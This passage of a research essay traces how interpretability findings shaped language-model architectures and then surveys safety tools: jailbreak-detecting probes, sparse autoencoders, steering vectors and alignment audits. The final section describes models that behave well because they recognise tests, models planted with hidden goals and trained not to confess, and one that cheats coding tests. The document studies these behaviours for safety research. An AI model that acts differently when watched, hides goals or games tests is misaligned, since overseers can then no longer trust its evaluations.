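The right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. They also found that adding a little attention to a convolutional model, only where the input required it, closed 97.4% of the gap to a full transformer.

*Zoology* credits mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration, along with earlier work on efficient architectures, so induction heads count as a *named inspiration* for it. But for its central measurement, the team sorted the models' predictions by type and compared the errors, which didn't require looking inside a network.

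### Mamba chooses what to remember

In the same month, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, reached a similar diagnosis and proposed a different remedy. Earlier state space models apply the same A, B and C to every token, so they treat an "um" in the same way as a surname that will matter later. Mamba computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. In the simplest case, the update becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

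where g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token x. When g is near 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its old state h. When g is near 1, the token replaces the state.

In models of about 350 million parameters, replacing the old state space layer inside an H3 block with the new one lowered perplexity substantially, from 10.30 to 8.95. Mamba's own block reached 8.69. At 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer with more than twice as many parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of the same size.

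Gu and Dao write that they built on intuition from two toy tasks, induction heads and selective copying. In selective copying, the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. The task adapts an older memory test for recurrent networks and did not come from the study of transformers.

The form of the update also has an older source, the gate of a recurrent network, which the equation above describes. Gu and Dao say they chose the formula for Δ because of this connection. Of the three changes, the one most clearly drawn from recurrent networks also helped most on its own. Making only Δ depend on the input lowered perplexity from 10.93 to 9.81, a bigger gain than doing the same for B or C alone. Making all three depend on the input lowered it to 8.71.

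Gu and Dao also explain why earlier state space models kept their parameters fixed. A model with fixed parameters can be trained as a convolution, which is fast, but one with varying parameters cannot. They wrote an algorithm that does the computation in the fastest part of a graphics processor's memory. They call selection "quite natural" and mention earlier attempts at special cases of it. On this account, slow computation held the field back more than any shortage of ideas about recall.

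The Mamba paper names induction heads as an inspiration. A toy task based on them helped show what earlier alternatives to attention lacked, but the solution came from recurrent gates and careful programming.

Mamba also achieved a striking result on the induction task. After training on strings of 256 tokens, it solved the task perfectly on strings of over a million, while no other method worked on strings more than twice the training length. But the task requires remembering only one thing, and the strings used just 16 different symbols. Mamba's state has a fixed size, so it can't hold an unlimited number of facts.

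### Based and the price of recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this limit in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. They showed that any model that reads a text in order and answers the multi-question recall test needs a memory that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Designers can therefore reduce memory below that level only by giving up some recall.

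Arora and colleagues' own model, Based, lets the designer choose how much memory it uses. It applies linear attention over the whole text and ordinary attention within a short sliding window. The linear attention carries information over long distances but is too imprecise to compare neighboring tokens, so the window handles those comparisons. They set the window at 64 tokens because graphics processors handle that size efficiently.

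At about 1.3 billion parameters, the transformer, Based and Mamba had similar perplexities of 7.26, 7.43 and 7.48, but their recall differed widely. On a test of finding information in documents, the transformer scored 73.2%, Based 24.4% and Mamba 12.9%. But the transformer generated only about one token per millisecond, while the other two generated about 25.

Studies of recall determined a design choice in Based, since the team learned from a recall test what each kind of attention lacked. The connection to induction heads is more remote, because the test came from *Zoology*, which had revised the tasks that H3 and Hyena used.

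The same comparison includes H3, the layer that owed most to induction heads. Little more than a year after its release, H3 was well behind both Mamba and the transformer. Among models with about 360 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens, its perplexity was 10.60, compared with 8.64 for Mamba and 8.39 for the transformer.

These papers also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Christopher Ré of Stanford co-authored H3, Hyena, *Zoology* and Based, and Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba. The papers' repeated credits to interpretability are good evidence of what one circle of researchers was reading, but weaker evidence that architecture research in general depended on interpretability.

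### An old task with a new justification

Researchers studied associative recall long before transformers. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, gave a recurrent network strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", for which the right answer is 9. The H3 paper uses nearly the same task and cites their work as its source. *Zoology* traces the subject back to work on associative memory in 1969 and John Hopfield's networks of 1982, and says that psychological models of human memory motivated this early research.

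Ba and colleagues also had a way of solving it. They gave the network a second set of weights that changes as it reads, by the rule

A(t) = λA(t−1) + ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ

The last term adds the current hidden activity h, multiplied by itself, to a table of associations, while λ makes older entries fade and η sets how strongly new ones are added. With 20 hidden units, the network made errors on 1.8% of the strings, compared with 60.8% for an LSTM. Linear attention builds its memory in much the same way, by adding products of keys and values. So six years before H3, researchers had both the test and a fixed-size memory that could pass it.

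This makes it hard to argue that induction heads were *necessary* for any of these models. State space models developed separately, starting with work on compressing signals, and the obstacle Mamba removed was largely speed. Someone could also have discovered the gap in recall by sorting a model's errors, as Arora's team did.

The finding did give researchers a reason to choose this task over others. Hyena's designers also tested counting, arithmetic and finding the most frequent symbol, and a toy task can't show by itself whether it matters for real language. Olsson's team had argued that recall matters a great deal, and Fu's team said it chose the tasks for that reason. The evidence for this was weakest for large models, but the 82% figure in *Zoology* suggests that the choice was a good one. Interpretability probably made this work happen somewhat sooner, though the papers don't show how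 much sooner.

Chan came to a similar view after reading the Mamba paper, and called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capability externalities. The earlier argument, that such advances were very unlikely to improve the leading models, now seemed substantially weaker to Chan. Chan thought these architectures might matter more than previously estimated, but still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because studying models on toy tasks was nothing new and Mamba's designers hadn't used the measure of induction from Anthropic's paper.

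### Hybrids in use

Companies have since released models that mix the two kinds of layer. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, have nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released a month earlier, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Gated DeltaNet stores associations in a matrix and corrects them as new ones arrive, so it is closer to the fast weights of 2016 than to Anthropic's circuit.

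Induction heads are linked to Granite through Mamba, but they were only an inspiration for Mamba, so by that route they are distant background to Granite. Mixing attention layers with state space layers also predates H3. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of GSS had already improved their model by adding attention layers. The limit on recall explains why a few such layers are worth the extra computation.

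Replacing attention has made it harder to inspect how these models recall earlier tokens. In a transformer, a researcher can see which earlier token an induction head attends to. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, point out that Mamba and Mamba-2 recall earlier content through selective updates to the state, without explicit pairs of keys and values, which makes the memory difficult to isolate or interpret. They propose forms of memory that are easier to interpret and demonstrate them on synthetic tasks. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba's states are very similar at matching positions in a repeated sequence, a sign that it detects the repetition. It also reports that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer before induction emerges.

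## Attention sinks, from analysis of BERT to deployed models

An induction head has something to copy only when a text repeats itself. At most other tokens, nothing earlier in the text is relevant to it, and the same is true of many other specialized heads. But in a transformer, each attention head's weights must add up to one at every token, so they can't all be zero. When nothing earlier is relevant, most of the weight in trained models goes to one or a few uninformative tokens, often the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

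### Why attention piles up on one token

A head turns the tokens' scores s into attention weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The head uses the weights to average the tokens' values, the lists of numbers that carry their information. Suppose a head can draw on four tokens and none of them is relevant. If all four scores are the same, whether 0 or −10, each token gets a weight of 25%, because only the differences between scores matter. The head then passes on an average of four irrelevant values.

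Now suppose that training has raised the first token's score to 5 and shrunk its value almost to zero. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token gets 148/151, or 98% of the attention, and the other three get about 0.7% each. The head therefore outputs almost nothing. If a relevant token with a score of 10 then appears, it gets 99% of the attention and the head works normally.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2024) named attention sinks and offered a reason why the first token usually becomes one. In models such as GPT and Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every token can therefore attend to the first one, which makes it the easiest to train into a sink.

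### Separator tokens in BERT

Researchers had seen the effect years earlier in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined what BERT had learned about language by recording the attention of its 144 heads on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. One head, for example, linked direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy.

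Each passage had up to 128 tokens and consisted of two paragraphs, with a special separator token after each. The two separators would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, but they got more than half in layers 6 to 10 of BERT's 12 layers. BERT's tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so a sink doesn't have to be the first token. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT might treat the separators differently because they appear regularly.

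"What Does BERT Look At?" considered whether separators collect a summary of each paragraph for other heads to use. If they did, heads processing a separator should attend to the whole paragraph. Instead, over 90% of the attention from separators went to separators. Another clue was that the head for direct objects attended mostly to separators when the current word wasn't a noun.

Clark and colleagues also calculated how much a slight change in each attention weight would affect BERT's error. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators would make hardly any difference. They speculated that heads might use separators as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, repeated this explanation.

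### Long conversations and the first four tokens

In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, was working on how a chatbot could keep up a conversation longer than the texts it was trained on. A transformer stores a key and a value for each earlier token, and the key helps determine the token's attention score. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

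When Xiao and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model read a 65,000-token book while storing the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, it predicted the text very badly, with a perplexity of 5,158. Recomputing those keys and values at every step lowered the perplexity to 5.43 but was very slow.

To find out what had gone wrong, they plotted the attention weights of a smaller Llama-2 model. Above the bottom two layers, heads attended heavily to the first token whatever the text was about. Dropping that token removes most of the sum in the softmax denominator. In the four-token example, the weights of the three remaining tokens would rise from 0.7% to 33% each, and a head that should do nothing would pass on a lot of irrelevant information.

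Xiao and colleagues then tested whether the first tokens mattered for their meaning or their position. Perplexity was 5.40 when they stored the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those four with line breaks, so position accounted for nearly all of the effect.

StreamingLLM permanently keeps the first four tokens. It needs no retraining, works on texts of four million tokens, and runs up to 22 times as fast as recomputing. This is a capability gain because it reduces the computation needed for long conversations, but it doesn't give a model a longer memory. In one test with room for 2,048 tokens, a Llama-2 model answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 back. Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA had added the method to their software by January 2024, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks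 Keep Language Models Stable*, a post by the first author.

Looking at the attention weights *determined a design choice*, since it showed the team which tokens to keep. It was probably not *necessary*, because Xiao and colleagues describe simultaneous work by Han and others, who studied why models fail on long texts and arrived at a similar pattern of attention.

The BERT study seems to have played no part in the discovery. Xiao and colleagues don't cite it, and in an appendix to the preprint, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), they present BERT's attention to separators as a result of their own analysis. In the August 2025 post, Xiao acknowledged that researchers had already observed the pattern in BERT. The team rediscovered the effect while looking for the cause of a specific failure, four years after Clark and colleagues described it.

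### The same effect in images and in rounded numbers

Darcet and colleagues, also at Meta, found a similar pattern that summer in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Attention concentrated on a few patches of plain background. The researchers added extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the picture, so that the model would no longer use background patches this way.

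Registers differ somewhat from sinks. According to Xiao and colleagues, the background patches in vision models held information about the whole picture, whereas a sink in a language model holds very little. Vision models also benefited from several registers, but when Xiao's team trained small language models with dedicated sink tokens, adding a second brought no substantial improvement over one. The two groups' results appeared at about the same time, and neither seems to have led to the other.

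Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had already reported both the BERT and the vision pattern in June 2023, in *Quantizable Transformers*. They work at Qualcomm, a chip maker, and were trying to store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32 to save memory and time. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If one number is a thousand times larger than the rest, those values have to cover such a wide range that most of the ordinary numbers round to the same value.

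Bondarenko and colleagues found that more than 97% of such outliers in the BERT layers they examined occurred at separators, periods and commas. They traced the outliers to attention heads that produce almost no output. Softmax can make a weight very small but never exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart, which requires ever larger numbers in the layer before. Converting BERT to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.49 to about 1,300 on average with ordinary softmax, but the 8-bit model's perplexity was 4.55 with a version of softmax that can output exact zeros.

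Here too, inspecting the attention heads determined a design choice. Bondarenko and colleagues cite Clark's study as consistent with their observations, not as the source of their idea, so it counts as a *background citation*.

Evan Miller proposed a simpler change in a 2023 essay, which Xiao and colleagues say also grew out of observations about quantization. Miller's "off-by-one" softmax adds 1 to the denominator:

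wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

If four tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax still gives each a weight of 25%. Miller's version gives each about 0.7%, and the weights no longer have to add up to one.

### The sink term in gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models whose weights anyone can download. Each attention head has a learned number b in its softmax:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

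With b = 0, this is Miller's formula. *Heads of Security* (2026), which builds on these models, describes the calculation as softmax with one extra score. The model discards that score's share of the attention without rescaling the other weights, so a head can ignore every token in the text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the term as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", and cites Miller and Xiao's team but not the BERT study. In the August 2025 post, Xiao wrote that the card explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but the card only notes the similarity and doesn't say where OpenAI got the idea.

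OpenAI's formula is also closer to Miller's proposal than to the dedicated sink token in Xiao's experiments. That token has its own key, so its score varies with the token the model is processing, while OpenAI's b is the same for every token. Still, the citation is for a specific component, which makes it more than a passing mention, and the link is best graded as a *named inspiration*, shared between Miller and Xiao's team.

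The card doesn't compare the models with versions that lack the term, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it helps. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says that the term reportedly makes training more stable, but OpenAI's description of the architecture doesn't mention this. Xiao speculated that the term might help OpenAI store the models in about 4 bits per weight. But the outliers that Bondarenko's team studied are in activations, and the card describes compressing only weights.

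The term doesn't remove sinks completely either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the smaller gpt-oss model still has first-token sinks, which rise and fall from layer to layer. This is probably because every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens, which often don't include the first. Xiao's team had found a related problem in 2023, when a small model trained with Miller's formula still needed several initial tokens to keep its perplexity stable.

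### Qwen's gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried another way of letting a head do nothing. Most of them worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. They compared more than 30 designs in models with up to 15 billion parameters, and the best one multiplies a head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the model's representation of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps each result to a number between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. In the best design, the gate's average value was 0.116, so it was closed most of the time.

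The table shows how much attention went to the first token in five of the 15-billion-parameter models, along with their perplexity. The last column gives the size of their massive activations, a few internal values far larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues had linked these to sink tokens in 2024.

| Design | First-token attention | Perplexity | Largest activation (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
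| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head, on its output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 94 |
| Same gate for all heads, on their output | 30.1% | 5.801 | 286 |
| Gate on the values, before attention combines them | 29.7% | 5.820 | 125 |
| Separate gate for each head that never closes below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 | 892 |

The gate that can't close barely reduces the sink, but achieves nearly half of the best design's improvement in perplexity. The shared gate achieves about 85% of the improvement, although 30% of the attention still goes to the first token. Most of the gain in perplexity therefore doesn't depend on removing the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra flexibility a gate provides. Without a gate, a head multiplies its inputs by two matrices in a row, which are equivalent to a single, more limited matrix.

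The gate on the values cut the largest activations by almost nine tenths but left a substantial sink, which shows that massive activations can be largely removed without removing the sink. The poor result for the shared gate agrees with an earlier finding in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), which gave heads learned biases that could absorb spare attention. When the heads in a layer shared these biases, the attention moved back to the first token.

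The gate seems to help most with long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained two smaller models, one with the gate and one without, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the gated model scored 79.8 at that length and the ordinary model 79.5, so the sink did little harm at lengths the models had trained on. Qiu and colleagues then adjusted how the models encode position so that the models could handle 128,000 tokens. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model relies on its sink to regulate attention and that the sink adapts poorly to the new position settings, but they acknowledge having no rigorous explanation.

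### An explanation that came after the gate

Qiu and colleagues set out to study gates, not the attention sink. Engineers have used gates in neural networks since the LSTM, but the team complained that nobody had properly isolated what gates do. An earlier design, Switch Heads, uses gates to choose among several experts, or alternative sub-networks. The team had noticed that it kept most of its advantage even with only one expert, when the gate had nothing to choose between.

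The paper discusses the sink mainly in the analysis after its main results. The researchers saw that the best gates were mostly closed, guessed that this might reduce the sink, and then measured whether it did. Research on sinks gave them a way to measure the effect and an explanation for some of the gate's benefits, but the paper cites it only as background for the design itself.

Bondarenko's team had proposed almost the same gate two years earlier, as an alternative to its modified softmax, after studying heads that produce almost no output. Qiu and colleagues call this the work most closely related to theirs, but they don't say it gave them the idea. Studying a model's internals was therefore helpful for inventing the gate but not necessary, since Qiu and colleagues, as far as their paper shows, reached it by comparing many variants.

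Other researchers have since tried to explain how the gate works. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) calls the original account "largely phenomenological", meaning it describes the effect without explaining the mechanism. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, Kim, Shin and Park found that the gate weakens the patterns a sink creates across tokens more than it weakens other patterns. Alibaba had already used the gate in Qwen3-Next before the paper was published in November 2026.

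*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces the sink in that older model to a particular circuit. It reports that setting one group of learned numbers, the query biases, to zero greatly reduces the sink. The paper came out in April 2026, too late to have influenced gpt-oss or Qwen3-Next.

### Kimi K3 and a small replication

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also uses the gate. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 24 use gated softmax attention over the whole text. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory, as state space models do.

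*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes that memory as a more finely controlled version of Gated DeltaNet. For each new token, the layer fades the old contents, looks up what the memory returns for the token's key, and stores only the difference from the new value:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁Dₜ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Dₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

Gated DeltaNet fades the whole memory at one rate, while in Kimi Delta Attention, D sets a separate rate for each dimension of the key, so the layer can keep some kinds of information and clear others. These layers have no softmax weights that must add up to one, so they have no spare attention to dispose of. K3 also replaces the usual running sum of layer outputs with Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw on earlier layers to different degrees.

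Other companies have chosen a term like OpenAI's. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, notes that MiMo-V2-Flash, like gpt-oss, has a learned term in the softmax denominator. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish such details, so it is hard to say how common either approach is.

In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues tested whether the gate removes sinks in very small models. They trained networks with about a million parameters to find a piece of information planted in a sequence of 96 symbols. On average, the first token received 31.6% of attention without the gate and 26.1% with it. The three runs without the gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so this difference could easily be chance, and Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

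Their gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen experiment. The networks had trained for only 1,500 steps and hadn't learned to close the gates, so the result is weak evidence against the gate in large models. Bondarenko and colleagues found that the gate reduced outliers in models of around 100 million parameters, which they trained for much longer.

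The same study produced a clearer result about what causes sinks. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ordinary network to predict only the final answer instead of every symbol along the way, first-token attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9%. The network found the planted information about equally often either way. This fits the softmax explanation, because a head needs a sink only if the model has to produce good output at positions where the head has nothing useful to add.

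Whether K3 itself has a sink is an open question. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Moonshot reported benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of first-token attention, and that the Qwen team's measurements stopped at 128,000 tokens. They have published thresholds for a future test, which would count first-token attention below 5% at every length as a fix and above 20% at any length as a failure.

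### Whether this was interpretability research

Clark's study was clearly interpretability research, since its aim was to explain what BERT computes. StreamingLLM is harder to classify. Xiao's team looked inside a model, proposed an explanation for what they saw and tested it, but they did this to make long conversations more efficient. Judged by its aim, StreamingLLM was efficiency research that used an interpretability method. Under a broader definition, like the one Christopher Potts of Stanford prefers, it would count as interpretability.

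Interpretability gets more credit on the broad definition, under which it produced a method that several companies put into their software and helped to inspire a component of gpt-oss. On the narrow definition, its main contribution was the BERT study, which the later teams cited in passing or not at all. The gains weren't capability externalities on either definition, because Xiao, Bondarenko and Qiu were all trying to make models cheaper or better.

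The rediscovery shows that Clark's finding was not necessary for what followed. The finding may have had so little effect at first because knowing that heads sometimes do nothing was of little practical use until engineers tried to drop old tokens or round off large numbers. When this caused problems, they found the reason within months by inspecting attention themselves.

Su and colleagues divide research on sinks into three overlapping stages: practical use from 2023, explanation from 2024, and attempts to remove sinks from 2025, which they present as building on the explanations. The gate in Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 doesn't fit that order well, because Qiu's team chose it for its performance and investigated the sink afterwards.

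## What the research gave to interpretability and safety work

Engineers studied attention sinks to make models run more efficiently, while other researchers look inside models to find out what the models are doing and whether they are safe. Their main tools are probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which all represent a feature as a direction in activation space.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a network's activations. To train one, researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that don't, run the model on all of them, and save the activations h from one layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

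p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The model itself doesn't change. Radford's team had trained a classifier of this kind when it came across the sentiment neuron. A probe adds very little computation, so a company can run one alongside a model all the time.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a probe for harmful requests. They trained it on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used different prompts, jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The probe still ranked harmful prompts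 above harmless ones about 99.9% of the time.

This result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A model computes its activations from the text, so a classifier can often recover facts about the text that have no effect on the output. For example, a probe might detect whether a sum is written in digits or words, even if the model does the same arithmetic in both cases.

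*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. An untrained network is therefore a useful control. Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Radford's team did when it fixed the value of the sentiment neuron.

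If a probe is only meant to flag harmful requests, it matters less whether the model uses the information, as long as the probe stays accurate.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that somebody has already thought of and labeled. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without such a list. They first compute how active each feature is, then rebuild the activation from the features:

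f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)
ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and f gives the amount of each. There can be over 100,000 features. In a common version, training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes feature activity. If three features have values of 4, 2 and 1, the penalty is 7λ. DeepMind's version counts the active features instead, so the penalty is 3λ. Researchers then try to name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

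Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had one clear success. In an early version of the harmful-request experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions, so they cleaned up the data. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with probes alone unless they had read through the data.

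But the same team found that sparse autoencoders were worse than probes at the detection task itself. A single feature couldn't properly separate even the training prompts. A classifier that used about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but lost accuracy on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features should have picked up fewer accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

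Part of the problem was lost information. When the team trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activations ĥ instead of the originals, the probes' scores (where 1 is perfect) fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also think "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not isolate it.

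DeepMind's researchers gave work on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing disappointing results elsewhere that were similar to their own. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could match the autoencoders even at detecting accidental patterns in data, the task at which DeepMind's autoencoders had succeeded.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the detection experiment was a poor test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder found every concept perfectly, a classifier restricted to a few concepts might not generalize better than one that can use everything. Marks also argued that an ordinary probe shouldn't count as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. If so, the result counts against interpretability in general, because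 a method that explains nothing performed better. But probes still belong to the record of representation research, because they rely on what networks represent internally, even if nobody learns from them how a model works.

### Steering vectors and DeepMind's change of aims

Steering vectors change a model's behavior. To compute one, researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and subtract the activations:

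v = h(honest) − h(dishonest)

Much of what the two texts share cancels out. When the model next runs, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations, h′ = h + αv, usually at every token. If α is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.

Steering provides the causal evidence that a probe lacks, because the output changes only if later layers respond to the direction. But the direction may mix several concepts. Any large disturbance can also change a model's behavior, so researchers compare the direction's effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

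Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used directions in activation space to check whether the model behaved well in safety tests only because it recognized them as tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, suppressing these directions made misbehavior somewhat more common in some sets of tests but not others, which suggests that recognition explained only part of the good behavior.

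Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discussed this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. He said the result came from a simple subtraction of activations, and that the field's long effort to reverse-engineer models almost completely had been useless here. That is a little unfair to that effort, since Anthropic had also used features from sparse autoencoders.

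Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda doubts that he learned much from this. The team made more progress once it asked what people could do with the autoencoders. They were good for coming up with possible explanations when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model, but probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

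The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then looks for a related task it can measure on current models. Nanda still thinks that researchers should explore out of curiosity, but that after about two weeks they should look for a task that tests whether they have found something true and useful. In a written summary published by Google DeepMind, the team acknowledges that the new scope includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he had become "a big convert to probes", though he also wanted a range of methods.

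*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the new approach, supports it overall but raises the question of how researchers would notice that a task no longer tracks the problem it stands for. The harmful-request probe illustrates the risk. It scored near-perfectly on two unfamiliar jailbreaks, but a future attack might change the activations in a way neither did.

### Audits of planted and real faults

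An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unintended behavior. To test auditing methods, researchers plant a behavior in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. In one such exercise in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Marks, who helped run it, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative to sparse autoencoders.

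People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent and made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. One version favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if at least one is right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

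| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |
| Helper model that writes opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Helper model that prompts the model to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Helper model that writes raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Steering with the honesty vector did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

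Tools that use a model's internals helped with the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The success rate averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

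That last result counts against the usual case for interpretability, that looking inside a model will matter most when it conceals something. But outside questioning didn't do well on the hardest models either. On those models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The agent was responsible for some of the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, seeing the relevant autoencoder features raised the number of runs in which the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation from one of 16 to eight, while two of the tools that don't use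 internals raised it to 15. A more capable agent might make better use of the evidence from inside a model. But planted behaviors may be easier to find by looking inside than ones that develop on their own, because narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations.

Anthropic has also used such tools on models it was about to release. In assessing Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with sparse autoencoder features and several other interpretability methods. One of these methods, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns activations into ordinary sentences. One language model writes a description z of an activation h, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is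 the rebuilt activation. This is the same as the first term of the sparse autoencoder's loss, with sentences in place of the feature list. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker well before it produced any foreign words. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

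The descriptions sometimes include details that are absent from the text, such as a particular king when the text names only the dynasty. So the team looks for themes that recur over several tokens and checks them by other means. In one check, the team edited a description of a half-finished poem by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making similar changes, then converted the difference into a steering vector. The vector changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts.

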